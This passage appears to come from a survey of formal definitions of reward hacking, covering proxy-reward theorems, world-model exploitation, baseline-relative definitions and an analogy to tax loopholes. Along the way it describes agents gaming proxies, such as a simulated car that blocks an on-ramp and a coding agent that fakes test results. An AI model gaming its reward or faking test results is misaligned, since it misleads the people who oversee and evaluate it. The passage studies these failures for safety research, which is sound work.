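The definition compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π. The environment is everything in the learning problem except the reward: the possible situations (called states), the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of starting in each state, and the discount factor γ. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the value of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

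J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If Π contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

A pair of rewards is unhackable on Π in two uninteresting cases. The rewards may be "equivalent", meaning that they rank all policies in Π in the same order, ties included. Or one of them may be "trivial", meaning that it gives every policy in Π the same value, so there is no order for the other to reverse. The remaining question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

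Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either ranking does not count as a reversal. If the owner prefers π′ to π and the proxy scores them equally, the proxy gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other. An agent with an unhackable proxy can therefore behave much worse than its owner would like, but it can't lower the true reward by raising the proxy.

The condition stays the same if R₁ and R₂ are swapped, even though the agent trains on only one of them. Skalse and colleagues considered restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy reward increases, but this gives the same condition. If R₁ is the proxy, π followed by π′ is already such a sequence.

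Hackability means that hacking could happen in training, not that it will. Training produces a series of policies that tend to score increasingly well on the proxy, but researchers cannot reliably predict which policies will appear. Skalse and colleagues therefore make no assumptions about which policies training will produce and ask only whether some improvement on the proxy could make the true reward worse. Training with a hackable pair of proxy and true reward may never lead to hacking, though an unhackable pair rules it out. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimizing them led to hacking in five of nine settings.

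### The cleaning robot

The household robot from the start of the comparison has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms it might clean. The table gives each policy's value under the true reward and two proxies, a new one that leaves out the kitchen and the earlier one that counts only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
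| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is still hackable, but the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. Ignoring the kitchen lowers a policy's score by at most 1, so a policy that cleans more rooms than another always scores at least as high. Many policies tie, however, and a robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom gets full marks, so it may never clean the kitchen.

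Another way to simplify a reward is to value every room equally. Suppose the kitchen is really worth 2 and the attic and bedroom are worth 1 and 1.5 in some order, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. The pair is unhackable because even the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, which is more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together but the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other two. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a proxy may omit details if together they matter less than any single detail it keeps.

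### Visit counts

The safe proxy in the table stops being safe once the robot can act at random. To see why, we can write a policy's value in terms of how often it takes each action in each state. The expected visit count F^π(s, a) is the average number of times policy π takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ of a visit.

Suppose γ = ½ and a robot cleans the attic at step 0 and the kitchen at every step after that. Its visit count is 1 for the attic and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 for the kitchen. If cleaning the attic pays 5 and cleaning the kitchen pays 2, the policy is worth 5 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 7. In general,

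J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The rewards work like prices and the visit counts like quantities, so value is linear in the visit counts.

Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start of a run and follows one of two policies to the end. Its visit counts are the average of the two policies' counts. Because value is linear in visit counts, the agent's value is also the average of the two policies' values, whatever the reward function.

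### Why almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues states that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is hackable unless the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the set the same way. A set of policies is open if every policy in it stays in the set after any small enough change to its action probabilities. The policies that give every action positive probability form an open set, so the theorem covers the set of all policies.

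The easiest proof allows non-stationary policies, which can depend on what happened earlier in the run, including the result of a coin flip. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are non-trivial rewards and the pair is unhackable. Let x be a best policy under R₁ and y a best policy under R₂. If x were strictly better than y under R₁ and strictly worse under R₂, the pair would be hackable. So x and y tie under at least one of the rewards, and one of them, π*, is therefore best under both. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ is worst under both.

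Now let π_λ be the policy that follows π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. By linearity,

J(π_λ) = λJ(π*) + (1 − λ)J(π⊥)

under either reward. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both values climb steadily from the worst to the best. Any policy π therefore has the same value as exactly one mixture under R₁, with some weight α, and as exactly one mixture under R₂, with some weight β. If α and β differ, take the mixture whose weight is halfway between them. Under one reward π is better than this mixture, and under the other it is worse, so the pair would be hackable. Hence α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by the same number.

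Applying the argument to the proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives a reversal. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards, with a true value of 3 and a proxy value of 2, and cleaning nothing is worst. A robot that cleans only the kitchen is a third of the way up the true scale and at the bottom of the proxy scale, so α = ⅓ and β = 0. The weight halfway between them is ⅙, which is the chance of rolling a six on a die. A robot that rolls a die, cleans everything on a six and otherwise does nothing has a true value of ½ and a proxy value of ⅓. Switching from the kitchen-only robot to this one raises the proxy reward from 0 to ⅓ but lowers the true reward from 1 to ½.

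This reversal is real but not alarming, because a robot that kept improving on the proxy would soon stop using the die and would instead clean the attic and bedroom every time, which is worth 2 to its owner.

If policies may depend only on the current state, the agent cannot remember a coin flip, so the proof is harder. In a hallway, an agent that flips a coin once and then sticks to "left" or "right" reaches one end, whereas an agent that flips at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a geometric argument. The visit counts of an open set of policies fill a solid region of space, and each reward divides that region into flat layers of equal value. If the layers of the two rewards cross anywhere, a small step from that point can raise one reward and lower the other. For an unhackable pair, the layers must therefore be parallel everywhere. The two rewards then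 rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, on the grounds that training should find a good one. It also applies if we consider only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

The result depends on the linear structure of rewards, because scores in general can differ in their rankings without being hackable. Skalse (2025), in a later summary also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of tanh(x), which rises everywhere, and ReLU(x), the larger of x and 0, which is flat for negative numbers and rises for positive ones. Neither falls when the other rises, but they are not equivalent, because ReLU ties all the negative numbers. No two rewards can be related like this on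 the set of all policies.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from human judgements are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using a learned reward to help train a policy, which developers should then check before deploying it. A reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes is also hackable if the true reward includes everything people care about, because the two rewards rank some policies differently.

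### Finite sets of policies

A second, more hopeful theorem shows that if Π is finite, then for any reward R₁ there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. The proof changes R₁ gradually into −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking. A ranking must become a tie before it can reverse, so stopping at the first new tie gives a reward that ties at least two policies R₁ ranks strictly, without reversing any of R₁'s rankings.

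As first published, the theorem required only that two policies in Π have different visit counts. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Suppose Π contains only policies A and B. A non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. Gradually changing one ranking into the other passes through a tie, but the reward is trivial at that point.

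Adding a fifty-fifty mixture of A and B does not help, because its value is always halfway between theirs, so it ties with them only if they tie with each other. If the third policy's visit counts lie off the line through those of A and B, a reward can give two of the policies the same value and the third a different one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor and the extra condition easy to meet. The cleaning robot's eight policies meet it, since their visit counts form the corners of a cube.

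When an infinite policy set contains no open set, the proxy may or may not be hackable. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 1 and proxy values of 1, 0 and 0. If Π contains A and every mixture of B and C, the proxy is unhackable. If Π also contains the mixtures of A and C, the proxy is hackable. The mixture that follows A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy value of 0.25, while B has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 0, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

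In a later summary, Skalse explains that the second theorem works essentially by altering R₁ very slightly, so that R₂ is almost the same on the policies in Π, and calls the result unlikely to be very helpful in practice. Randomization is a further difficulty. In the die-rolling robot example, the proxy without the kitchen was unhackable on the eight deterministic policies but became hackable once the robot could randomize, and many learning agents randomize while they explore.

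### Simplification

Designers often hope that a proxy can be a simpler version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call R₂ a simplification of R₁ if it keeps all of R₁'s ties, never reverses a strict ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. Unlike hackability, simplification is not symmetric, because R₂ may lose distinctions that R₁ makes but may not add any.

For example, suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 2 and 4. All eight policies then have different true values, from 0 to 7. A proxy that values the rooms at 0, 2 and 4 is a simplification, because it ties policies that differ only in the attic and keeps the rest in order.

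A true reward with many ties is harder to simplify. If the rooms are worth 1 each, a simplification must keep the three single rooms tied by giving them equal values. Equal positive values reproduce the original ranking, and equal values of zero make the proxy trivial, so no useful simplification exists. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable on the eight policies, but it isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when the owner values them equally. A third theorem gives a general test for finite sets of policies, which compares the number of independent constraints that the ties impose with the variety of the policies.

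Skalse and colleagues liken simplification to quantilization, a proposal in which the agent picks at random from the top few percent of policies instead of looking for the best one. Both treat a group of good policies as equal.

### When the model of the world is wrong

The two rankings may also disagree when the reward is perfect. Many AI systems plan with a world model, a program that predicts what will happen after each action, and the model may be wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues define "exploitation" by keeping the reward fixed and comparing the true environment T with a model T′. The pair is exploitable if some two policies satisfy

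J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Their proofs include a small example, which can be illustrated with a staircase. A robot earns 1 at each time step while it is upstairs. If it falls down the stairs, it can't climb back up and earns nothing more. Walking on the left is safe, but walking on the right carries a 10% risk of falling at each time step. With γ = 0.9, always walking on the left is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and always walking on the right is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3. If the robot's model swaps the two sides, it predicts 5.3 for the left and 10 for the right. A robot that plans with this model will walk on the right, even though its reward function is exactly what its designer wanted.

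The geometric proof for rewards does not carry over to models. It relies on a policy having one set of visit counts in a shared environment, with its value under each reward linear in those counts, but the same policy has different visit counts under two models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work directly with action probabilities. At each policy, they compare the directions in which value rises fastest under the two models. The models rank all policies alike if these directions agree everywhere. If they differ at any policy, a small change to that policy can improve it under one model and worsen it under the other.

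As with rewards, two non-trivial models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, unless they are equivalent. The proof also covers reward functions, so the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a case of exploitation as a case of hacking. Take the two policies that the model misranks, stay in the true environment, and define a new reward

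R′ = F^π′ − F^π

which pays for whatever π′ does more often than π and charges for whatever it does less often. The value of π′ under R′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is positive. The original reward puts π on top and R′ puts π′ on top, so the two are hackable. For the staircase, R′ pays the robot for walking on the right.

The rewriting guarantees only that R′ reverses the order of one chosen pair of policies, so R′ may not reproduce the faulty model's whole ranking. To construct R′, a person must also already know which two policies the model ranks in the wrong order.

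The reverse rewriting, from a wrong reward to a wrong world model, is not always possible. The cleaning robot makes one decision, and its reward depends only on the rooms it chooses to clean. A world model predicts what happens after that decision, which does not affect the reward, so no error in the model can change the ranking of policies. The attic-only proxy is still hackable. In this sense hacking is the broader notion, because a wrong reward can misrank policies in settings where a wrong model cannot.

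The result about finite sets does not carry over to models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with two states, each with one correct action that earns a reward of 1, and an equal chance of starting in either state. With γ = 0.9, always choosing correctly has a value of 10 and never choosing correctly has a value of 0. A policy that is correct in only one state has a value between 0.5 and 9.5 under any model. Every model therefore ranks these three policies the same way, so no model can give a different ranking without reversals. No error in the model could mislead an agent choosing among the three, but the example shows that the earlier theorem fails for models. Nobody has yet found a simple condition that rules out exploitation on finite sets.

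A guarantee is possible if the designer can tolerate small reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two models ε-exploitable if they reverse some two policies and each model puts the gap at more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, measures how far ahead the agent looks. Exploitation by more than ε is impossible if

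1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

In the staircase example δ = 0.1. If the designer tolerates ε = 1, the formula's limit on the effective horizon is about 4.2. The robot's effective horizon of 10 exceeds this limit, and the actual reversal is 10 − 5.3 = 4.7. If the risk on the right were 1% instead of 10%, the limit would rise to 11 and the same horizon would be safe, with a reversal of about 0.8. The formula is the best possible across all cases, but in a particular case its bound on the reversal can be far above the actual value. For two exploitable pairs that the researchers found by computer search, the actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

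### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, mainly because of its symmetry. A pair counts as hackable if some policy has a low proxy value and a high true value, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. They make an exception for simple behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value, because an agent might learn it early and its designers might come to trust the proxy before further training made things worse.

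They suggest two ways to relax the definition. The first is to ignore a reversal unless the true values of the two policies differ by more than some ε. For the robot that can randomize, every reversal under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen involves a true-value difference of less than 1, the value of one room, so with ε = 1 this proxy would count as safe. The attic-only proxy would still be hackable. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, has a true value of 2.9 and a proxy value of 0.9, whereas one that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. The second is to weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. That would be closer to what designers care about, but it requires assumptions about how training proceeds, which the original definition was meant to avoid.

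The theorems also cover only problems that have finitely many states and actions and whose rewards depend only on the current step.

Hackability also does not measure harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that knowing a pair is hackable does not reveal whether the agent's eventual policy will be beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. For example, the attic-only proxy is hackable, but any robot that maximizes it will clean the attic, which leaves the owner better off than having no robot. Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors use a definition that instead compares the optimized policy with a baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

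## Hacking as doing worse than a baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tests whether the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than a baseline policy, meaning the ordinary behaviour the designer already has or has in mind. This requires a single comparison, instead of checking every pair of policies for a reversal.

### Two demands on a definition

Laidlaw and colleagues think the informal definition of reward hacking leaves open what counts as a proxy. If a designer trained an agent on the true reward multiplied by −1, the true reward would fall, but few people would call that hacking, because the negated reward was never a reasonable substitute for the true one. The informal definition also leaves open how far the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. A language model that trains too long on a learned reward eventually produces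 nonsense, which is clearly hacking. It is less clear whether mediocre answers count, so the definition needs a threshold.

The baseline policy determines both which proxies are reasonable and when optimizing one counts as hacking. Designers usually write a reward with some range of behaviour in mind, and they fit learned rewards to ratings of behaviour that an earlier policy produced. The baseline represents this behaviour, and a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over it. Optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if the resulting agent gets less true reward than the baseline, because the designer would have done better to use the baseline.

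The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, the proxy is average speed, and the baseline imitates a standard model of human driving. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent trained to maximize average speed stopped its car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, and everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

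### Correlation and the threshold

Let R be the true reward for a single step, P the proxy reward for that step, and π₀ the baseline policy. Laidlaw and colleagues rescale visit counts to add up to 1, so the values J_R and J_P are average rewards per step. The standard deviations σ_R and σ_P measure how widely the two rewards vary under the baseline. The correlation is

r = average of [(R − J_R(π₀)) / σ_R] × [(P − J_P(π₀)) / σ_P]

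where the average runs over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Each bracket shows how far a step lies above or below the baseline's average. The product is positive when both rewards are on the same side of their averages, so r is high when they tend to move together. Its largest possible value is 1 and its smallest is −1.

A reward is a correlated proxy if r > 0. The proxy is hackable if

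J_R(π) < J_R(π₀) for some policy π that maximizes J_P

The cleaning robot and its attic-only proxy illustrate this. Suppose the owner has an old robot that does one of four things each day, with equal probability.

| Old robot's day | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Cleans the attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cleans all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
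| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The standard deviations are about 1.12 and 0.5, and r is about 0.89, so the proxy looks good. It is still hackable, because a new robot that cleans only the attic every day gets the highest possible proxy reward but a true reward of 1, which is less than 1.5.

The condition r > 0 excludes the true reward multiplied by −1, for which r = −1. It sets no minimum above zero, so a reward with a correlation of 0.01 also counts as a proxy.

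### Five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the baseline, and training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward below the baseline's. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs; higher is better, and the units differ between rows. The last column shows the best result when the researchers also penalized the agent for deviating from the baseline.

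| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Baseline policy | Baseline | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Counts speed, not commute time | Imitates human driving | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits political costs | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the price of insulin first | Imitates a standard controller | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
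| Chatbot | Comes from a small, less robust model of human preferences | Chatbot before reward training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | Also pays for standing where all tomatoes look watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The drops are large, but they are limited evidence for the definition. Three of the environments came from earlier research on reward hacking, and the researchers tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. The tests therefore show that the definition covers recognized cases of hacking, but they don't show that it excludes behavior that isn't hacking. In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was also a learned model, and the researchers found that it too could be hacked with enough optimization.

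### What staying close to the baseline guarantees

Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so their behaviour gives no evidence about how speed relates to commute time when someone does. An agent that keeps to what the baseline often does should be safer. The main theorem makes this exact:

[J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J_P(π) − J_P(π₀)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which the designer cannot measure. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus a charge for moving away from the baseline. The distance χ², called the chi-squared divergence, compares the rescaled visit counts of the two policies:

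χ² = Σ (F^π − F^π₀)² / F^π₀

It is large when the new policy often does things that the baseline rarely did. The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the baseline never did.

The proof measures both rewards in standard deviations from the baseline's average and splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the baseline, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average remainder by changing what it visits, which is how it can improve the proxy without improving the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to √((1 − r²)χ²).

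For the old robot, r² = 0.8. Suppose a new robot chooses at random each day whether to clean all three rooms or only the attic and bedroom. Then χ² = 1, and the theorem guarantees a true reward at least 0.69 above the baseline, while the actual improvement is 1. If the new robot always cleans only the attic and bedroom, then χ² = 3, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.28, and the actual improvement is 0.5. The theorem gives no guarantee for a robot that cleans only the attic, because the old robot never did that.

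Designers can use the result by training an agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The right side of the inequality is zero for the baseline, so a policy that maximizes the right side cannot do worse than the baseline. But it may do no better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the baseline on both rewards but the right side never rises above zero. Penalized agents beat the baseline in all five test environments, but the table reports results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know how to choose that strength.

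Chatbot developers commonly penalize changes in action probabilities rather than changes in visit counts. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer but can differ greatly over a long task. In the insulin environment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the baseline kept similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement over the baseline.

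### Proxies that leave something out

In an earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that omit part of what people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and an optimizer gradually changes the world to raise the proxy's value.

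In their example, a platform that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a true value of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The optimizer continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach 0, which leaves true value at about 14.1, lower than at the start.

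Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits has fallen to its minimum. If one had not, the optimizer could lower it further and spend the freed resources on the proxy. They also show that true value must eventually fall below a chosen level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that anyone who kept changing the world in one direction would eventually run out of resources or make the world worse than the chosen level. When both conditions hold for the level that a baseline sets, the proxy fails against that baseline whichever optimization method the agent uses.

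The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness does not explain when proxies do harm. In one of his examples, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is happiness alone, neither can be negative, and resources require

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true value ends at about 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of x = y = 3, where true value is 6, but better than one of x = y = 2, where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases. If beauty could fall to −10, true value would end at about −5.7, which is worse than either starting point. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can do harm in such cases too.

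He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave the world worse off. The condition holds for the world that starts at 3 and fails for the one that starts at 2. It fits the examples well, but it assumes most of what it is meant to explain, because it directly implies that the world is worse than before once the omitted features fall to their minimum.

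Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either keeping the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a true gain, or updating the proxy as the world changes. Neth replies that their updating method requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, even though they used a proxy because measurement was difficult.

### Harm measured against deploying no agent

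Marklund and colleagues object that Laidlaw and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open. If the baseline is very good, an agent can do worse than it and still benefit people. A single baseline also provides no scale, so an agent slightly below it gets the same classification as one far below it.

Marklund and colleagues use two reference values. The baseline value, V₀, is the true value that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent and life goes on as before. Performance below V₀ is detrimental. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, the events follow the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program, independently of the designer's preferences. For η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

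V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In one illustration, a person has spent a long time building a city out of blocks in the computer game Minecraft. If every block were random, there would almost certainly be no city. That would be a catastrophe for the builder, but a malicious agent could do worse by building a city the builder would detest. In a smaller example on a grid, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the difference between them, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that achieves 7.7, like a robot that knocks over a vase, is detrimental but far from catastrophic.

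Unlike hackability or a single threshold, the scale separates small losses from disasters. But the argument that simple distributions are catastrophic is informal, and Marklund and colleagues accept that someone could construct a programming language in which the best possible city has the shortest description.

The baseline of deploying no agent is also ambiguous, because it depends on what would happen without the new agent. If the owner of the attic-cleaning robot would otherwise have a dirty house, V₀ is 0 and the new robot's true reward of 1 is a benefit. If the owner would otherwise keep the old robot, V₀ is 1.5 and the new robot is detrimental.

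### Choosing the baseline

The same problem affects Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Suppose the old robot had spent half its days idle and the other half cleaning only the attic. The attic-only proxy would then correlate perfectly with the true reward, and the baseline would be worth 0.5. Any robot that maximizes the proxy earns at least 1, so the proxy would no longer be hackable, even though neither reward function has changed.

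Researchers trying to limit the side effects of AI systems have compared several baselines. *Low impact agency* (2023) considers the starting state, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent stopped acting now. For an agent that doses insulin, these are the patient's condition when the agent started, their condition if the agent had never treated them, and their condition if it stopped treating them now. An agent that gives too little insulin may do better than no treatment but much worse than a standard controller.

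Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out. A driver who does nothing in a moving car will soon run off the road. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better version of inaction, but finds such baselines hard to define without referring to the task.

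A definition can also compare each policy with the one before it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) counts a training update as reward hacking if it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If training raises an agent's true reward from 1 to 10 and a later update lowers it to 9 while raising the proxy, that update is hacking. It would not be hacking if the baseline were the agent's initial policy, because 9 is still higher than 1.

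With any threshold below the best possible result, some disappointing outcomes won't count as hacking. A robot that maximizes the proxy that leaves out the kitchen has a true reward of at least 2, above the original old robot's 1.5, so that proxy is not hackable even if the kitchen stays dirty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which deals with tasks that have no good baseline policy, compares the result with the best possible policy instead. By that standard, a proxy is misspecified if the robot maximizing it has a true reward of 2 out of 3. But the standard puts a slightly imperfect robot in the same category as a destructive one.

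A baseline can also miss behaviour that most people would call hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an exploit may be present from the beginning, or may raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. For example, a coding agent might learn to fake its test results while writing code as good as before. If the true reward measures only code quality, the agent has not fallen below its baseline, so under this definition it has not hacked its reward.

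## Do the definitions translate into one another?

The coding agent that fakes its test results is a hacker in ordinary speech but not under the baseline definition. The legal accounts differ in a similar way on gifts that save tax. To see how far the legal and machine-learning definitions match, we can apply each one to the acts in the asset example. Unless a source is named, we derived the results from the published definitions, and the sources don't state them.

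The derivations use three scores. The rule score is 1 for a lawful act and 0 for an unlawful one. The purpose score is the tax collected, assuming the rule is meant to tax whoever controlled the asset when the choice was made. The payoff is what the family has left.

| Act | Rule score | Purpose score | Family's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Give | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 | 40 |
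| Lottery: keep with 90%, hide with 10% | 0.9 | 36 | 58 |

### The rule as the proxy

In the mismatch account, the law's wording is an imperfect stand-in for its purpose, so the natural translation is to use the rule score as the proxy and the purpose score as the true reward. The two scores are hackable if they rank some pair of acts in strictly opposite orders. Keeping and giving each beat hiding on both scores. Keeping and giving tie on the rule score, but their purpose scores are 40 and 10. No pair is reversed, so the scores are unhackable on these three acts, even though giving is a loophole under the mismatch account.

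By the definitions of Skalse and colleagues, the rule score is a simplification of the purpose score, because it gives equal scores to two acts that the purpose score ranks differently and never reverses the purpose score's ranking. The loophole is this tie. Their definition of hackability requires a reversal, so the loophole doesn't make the rule score hackable.

Scoring the law as 1 or 0 matches how courts mostly work. Sandroni and Katz (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, ask why a case that is sixty percent of the way into a legal category does not get sixty percent of the treatment. They answer that in-between cases generally cannot be ranked by how far they belong, so courts put each one entirely in or entirely out of the category.

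When the purpose is also yes-or-no, a yes-or-no rule can still reverse a pair of acts, but only if it permits one that defeats the purpose and forbids one that does not. If C is the set of acts that defeat the purpose and F is the set that the law forbids, the first act is in C ∖ F and the second is in F ∖ C. The restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign permits the bear and forbids the guide dog, so it is hackable against the purpose of preventing disturbance. A rule that permits some acts that defeat the purpose, but forbids only acts that defeat it, has loopholes but no reversals.

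Lotteries change this result. Suppose the holder keeps the asset and declares the income with probability 90%, and hides the income with probability 10%. The lottery has a rule score of 0.9 and a purpose score of 36, while giving has 1 and 10. The rule score now favours giving and the purpose score favours the lottery. If the holder keeps with probability p and otherwise hides, the same reversal occurs whenever

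p < 1 and 40p > 10

so any p between ¼ and 1 will do. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues guarantees such a reversal, because neither score is trivial and the two do not rank all lotteries alike.

The reversal matters little for a single taxpayer, because a court judges the return that the holder filed, not a compliance rate, but it matters more for a population. If 90 holders in 100 keep and declare while 10 hide, the compliance rate is 90% and the average tax is 36. If all 100 give, the compliance rate is 100% and the average tax is 10. A tax authority rewarded for its compliance rate could therefore raise that rate by encouraging gifts, even though it would collect less tax. This would be a standard case of reward hacking by the authority rather than the family.

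Whether the pair of scores is hackable on the three plain acts also depends on how we score hiding. A score of 0 treats everything a caught hider pays as a penalty. In the original illustration, half of all hiders are caught and owe 120, which includes the 40 of tax they should have paid. If recovered tax counts towards the purpose, hiding brings in 20 on average, more than the 10 from giving. Giving then scores higher than hiding on the rule but lower on the purpose, so the pair is hackable without any lottery.

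### The payoff as the proxy

Bengio and colleagues treat profit, not the law, as the company's reward. In the asset example, the equivalent is the family's payoff, which is 90 for giving and 60 for keeping. The purpose score is 10 for giving and 40 for keeping, so the two scores already rank these options in opposite orders.

The choice of proxy matters because a law limits someone else's objective, while a reward is the objective. *The (Non) Economic Properties of the Law* (2021) models a law-abiding citizen as someone who maximizes a personal utility function u over the legal options. If B is the option set and L(B) contains its lawful members, the citizen chooses

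D(B) = the option x in L(B) with the highest u(x)

The law removes some options, and the citizen chooses among the rest according to their own interests. For the holder, L(B) contains both keeping and giving, and u ranks giving higher. An agent trained only on the rule score would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

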